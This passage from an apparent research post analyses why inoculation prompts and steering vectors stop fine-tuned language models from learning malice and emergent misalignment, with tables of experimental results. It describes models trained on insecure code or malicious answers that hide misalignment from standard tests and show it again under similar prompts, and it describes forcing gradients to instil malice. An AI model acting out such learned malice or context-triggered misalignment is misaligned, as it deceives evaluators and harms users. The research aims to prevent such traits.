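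But the average may hide a large change in a few tokens. Suppose one token in ten expresses the malice and these tokens account for the whole fall in loss. Their loss would then fall by an average of about 3.45, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.63. Grant and colleagues didn't measure these tokens' loss separately, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the lower-error explanation for prompts.

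Their results for other models make it harder to defend a simple link between the initial loss and the protection:

| Model | Added during training | Change in initial loss | Malice after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Nothing | 0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | One malicious prompt | −0.08 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Steering, strength 2 | −0.11 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Nothing | 0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | One malicious prompt | −0.68 | 0.9 |
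| Qwen2.5-14B | Ten malicious prompts | −0.63 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Steering, strength 3 | +0.39 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | 0 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One malicious prompt | −0.14 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering, strength 6 | +3.73 | 55.8 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, one fixed prompt and a prompt chosen at random from ten lowered the loss by almost the same amount, but only the fixed prompt protected the model almost completely. The original 7-billion-weight model showed the same pattern. Its malice score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. The protection therefore depends heavily on using the same text every time, as the context explanation predicts.

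The lower-error explanation fits the results better for models that already have the trait. Such a model predicts malicious answers well without a prompt, so a prompt has little error left to remove. Grant and colleagues took the model that scored 91.7 and trained it again on the same data. Compared with no defence, the three prompts lowered its final score by only 0.7 points, whereas steering lowered it by 61.0. In a model with a milder version of the trait, single fixed prompts lowered the score from 34.3 to 25.5 on average, and steering lowered it to 2.1.

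### Which way the gradient pushes

To test the direction explanation, Grant and colleagues looked at the activations $h$ after the 20th of the model's 28 layers. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is the direction in which $h$ would have to move to lower the loss fastest. They compared it with the "evil" steering vector $v$:

$$C = \cos(-\nabla_h L,\, v)$$

A positive $C$ means that the data push the activations towards malice, and a negative $C$ means that they push them away from it. Averaged over tokens, $C$ was 0.012 without a defence, 0.015 with neutral prompts, 0.002 with the malicious prompts and −0.021 with the steering vector. The values are small because the activations have thousands of dimensions. The malicious prompts nearly removed the push towards malice, and the steering vector reversed it.

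This gradient is an indirect measure, because training changes activations only through the weights. But when Grant and colleagues took single SGD steps with the defence in place and then removed it, the activations at this layer had moved less towards malice than after an undefended step. This was true for all 100 sequences they tested with steering and for 93% with the prompts.

The direction of the push also explains why steering raised the loss. Since steering adds $\epsilon v$ at every token, where $\epsilon$ is the strength, a slightly stronger vector changes the total loss at the rate

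$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v$$

If the loss falls as the vector gets stronger, the vector supplies less of the trait than would best fit the data, and the gradient pushes the activations towards the trait. If the loss rises, the vector supplies too much, and the gradient pushes them away from it. The sum is zero at the minimum, where it changes sign.

For the sum, this follows from the chain rule. The average cosine counts every token equally, however small its gradient, so it changes sign near the minimum but not necessarily at it. In the main experiment, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. With the malicious prompts, the minimum moved to 0.25, which suggests the prompts already supplied much of the same shift.

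At a strength of 2, the steering vector overshoots. After training, with the vector removed, the activations were 7.0 units further from malice than in the original model. Training without a defence had moved them 5.7 units towards malice, and training with the prompts had moved them 2.2 units towards it. The steering result fits the delta rule, in which an error's sign matters as well as its size, but it contradicts the claim that the protection comes from a smaller total error. Grant and colleagues similarly describe the loss and the gradient's direction as two summaries of the same errors.

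They also changed the gradient directly. During backpropagation, at every layer and token, they forced its component along $v$ to push away from malice, forced it to push towards malice, or removed it. The table gives the malice scores after one epoch.

| Defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from malice | Forced towards malice | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
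| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Malicious prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the gradient's direction was enough to prevent the trait or override either defence. Forcing it towards malice created the trait even from harmless data, with a score of 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect on an undefended model. But forcing the gradient is a much cruder intervention than either defence. Forcing it towards malice made the undefended model far less coherent within one epoch, and forcing it away did so over three epochs.

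The last column is more informative about how the defences normally work. Removing the component from an undefended model hardly changed the result, so merely reducing the push along $v$ to zero doesn't protect a model. The prompts also worked just as well without the component. Steering lost about 30% of its protection, so reversing the push explains part of its effect. At most about 8% of steering's change to the gradient, measured by squared length, lay along $v$, and the rest was in other directions.

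Grant and colleagues measured the cosine for six more traits, including sycophancy and talking like a pirate, and for malice on the three other models. Steering moved the cosine further than prompts did in every case except answering in Spanish, but the size of the shift didn't predict the strength of the protection. For making up facts, steering moved the cosine almost 16 times as far as prompts did but lowered the trait only from 99.3 to 86.0, while prompts lowered it to 60.7. For answering in Spanish, steering at a strength of 2 left the cosine almost unchanged and still blocked the trait completely.

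The cosine was more useful for predicting whether a vector for one trait would protect against another. Before training, the "evil" vector made a very weak push away from sycophancy strong, but the sycophancy vector didn't reverse the push towards malice. In training, the "evil" vector at a strength of 5 lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered malice only from 91.7 to 81.4.

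### Traits tied to the training context

The loss and the cosine don't measure whether a model has learned a trait that it shows only in certain contexts. Riché and Warncke (2026) call such learning conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep traits from appearing without the prompt.

Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier experiments on inoculation prompting and added irrelevant prompts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." Some of these prompts suppressed traits substantially. In one experiment, the models were trained on answers that were both French and playful. When tested without any added text before the question, the models trained with irrelevant prompts showed neither trait. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment.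 Training with one ordinary system prompt and testing with another also reduced it significantly.

The effect wasn't universal. When the training data was maths answers in capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more to ordinary chat. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences between prompts.

Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, often thousands. If the protection came only from making the trait easier to predict, rephrasing should matter little, as long as each version asks for the trait equally clearly. In some cases, the wanted trait returned and the unwanted one stayed low, but more often the unwanted trait came back too. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the protection against emergent misalignment altogether.

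Riché and Warncke conclude that context explains part of the protection, but they can't say how much. They still think that inoculation prompts, when they work well, mainly act on the unwanted trait. They suggest that the model already connects such a prompt with the trait, so training can quickly strengthen that connection, which removes the pressure to learn the trait more generally.

They also point out that some prompts ask for exactly what the training data teach. The loss then starts near its minimum, so the prompt prevents almost all learning instead of blocking some traits and allowing others. This is the simplest form of the lower-error explanation, and it may account for some results that look like selective protection.

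### Why irrelevant prompts failed in one study

Arbitrary prompts barely reduced malice in the experiments of Grant and colleagues. Models trained with random facts kept 97% of the malice, and models trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. The proposed explanation for the conflicting results is the system prompt. Grant and colleagues put the inoculation prompts in the user's message and normally used the same system prompt, "You are an LLM chatbot", for training and testing, so their tests kept part of the training context.

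Testing the models with Qwen's default system prompt instead lowered the malice score from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation prompting and from 33.3 to 4.8 after steering. It lowered the undefended model's score by only 6.7 points. Most of the malice that remained after either defence therefore depended on the training context. The steering result matters because steering's protection might otherwise seem unrelated to prompts.

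The system prompt can't explain the whole disagreement. In another test, Grant and colleagues followed the training recipe of Tan and colleagues, which puts the inoculation prompt in the system prompt during training and tests with the default system prompt. Neutral instructions and random facts still gave no protection. The remaining difference may depend on what the data teach. One reply in a discussion of Riché and Warncke's results suggests that context dependence mainly affects traits that arise indirectly, like emergent misalignment. The malicious answers taught malice directly, which fits that suggestion, but French and playfulness also appeared directly in the training answers, and irrelevant prompts still suppressed them.

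Prompts related to some part of the data had broader effects. When Grant and colleagues trained on malicious answers in capitals, a single prompt asking only for capitals left 18% of the malice, and a single prompt asking for malice left 2% of the capitalisation. Lower error on the targeted trait alone does not easily explain this. The result fits the idea that a prompt with some connection to the answers makes it easy for training to tie all the answers' traits to that prompt. However, the effect depends on the recipe, and with Tan and colleagues' recipe the capitals prompt left 79% of the malice.

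### Behaviour that returns with similar prompts

*Conditional misalignment* offers evidence that a model can still learn something about a trait when trained with an inoculation prompt. It found that after GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, harmless system prompts asking for truthfulness or honesty could produce misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so training must have changed the weights in a way that ordinary tests missed.

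In another experiment, the data taught a harmful persona. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never adopted it. When the inoculation prompt was restored, they adopted it almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Prompts that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt could also bring the persona back, as could prompts that asked for the opposite. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

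This kind of context dependence also occurs without inoculation. GPT-4o fine-tuned on a dataset of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful answers gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to format them as code. *Conditional misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning lowers the loss partly through a general change in behaviour and partly through changes tied to particular contexts, and that common defences mainly reduce the general part.

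Prediction error may still influence how much of the behaviour stays tied to the context. In one test, models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Restoring the prompt after training made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on answers it wrote itself under that prompt, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers. A model should predict its own answers better, so it has less to learn from them. Across five datasets that ranged from a model's own answers to answers increasingly unlike its own, conditional misalignment also rose with the loss on the training data. But the answers differed in more than their loss, and training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B.

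Adding written reasoning to the training answers had a similar benefit. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the restored prompt was 18.4% after training on ordinary answers and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. The reasoning could make the wrong answers less surprising by explaining that the user wanted them. However, training on the same data with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so the reasoning text itself accounted for a small part of the improvement.

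### Measuring the error that matters

The lower-error explanation remains plausible for prompts, particularly because they can prevent a trait much better than they can remove one. It fails for steering if "error" means the average loss. The direction explanation has the best causal evidence, but the direction Grant and colleagues tested explains only part of steering's protection and apparently none of the prompts'. Context dependence clearly occurs with both methods. It best explains why one fixed prompt protects so much better than ten, but it doesn't explain why arbitrary prompts so often fail.

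The most useful measurement still to be made is the missing probability on the tokens that carry the trait. Researchers could find these tokens by training one model on the malicious answers and another on harmless answers to the same questions, then marking the tokens in the malicious answers where the two models' predictions differ most. They shouldn't use the inoculation prompt to choose the tokens, because that would favour tokens whose error the prompt lowers.

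They would have to track this error throughout training. A single fixed prompt may lower the initial error no more than ten different prompts do, but the model could learn to connect one prompt with the trait much faster. The error would then disappear sooner, leaving less of it to drive a general change. In that case, the error would fall because the model learns to tie the trait to the prompt, and the two explanations would describe the same process.

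After training, researchers could restore the prompt or vector and compare the model with the original model under the same conditions:

| Explanation | Error on trait-bearing tokens during training | Trait when the prompt or vector returns |
|---|---|---|
| Lower error | Small, and smaller when protection is stronger | About the same as in the original model |
| Reversed direction | Possibly large, but pushing against the trait | Less than in the original model |
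| Context dependence | Large at first, then falling as the model ties the trait to the context | More than in the original model |

A second comparison could hold the initial error on these tokens constant and vary only the number of prompts. If protection still weakened as prompts were added, the initial error couldn't be the cause. The Qwen2.5-14B result already suggests this, but only for the loss averaged over all answer tokens.
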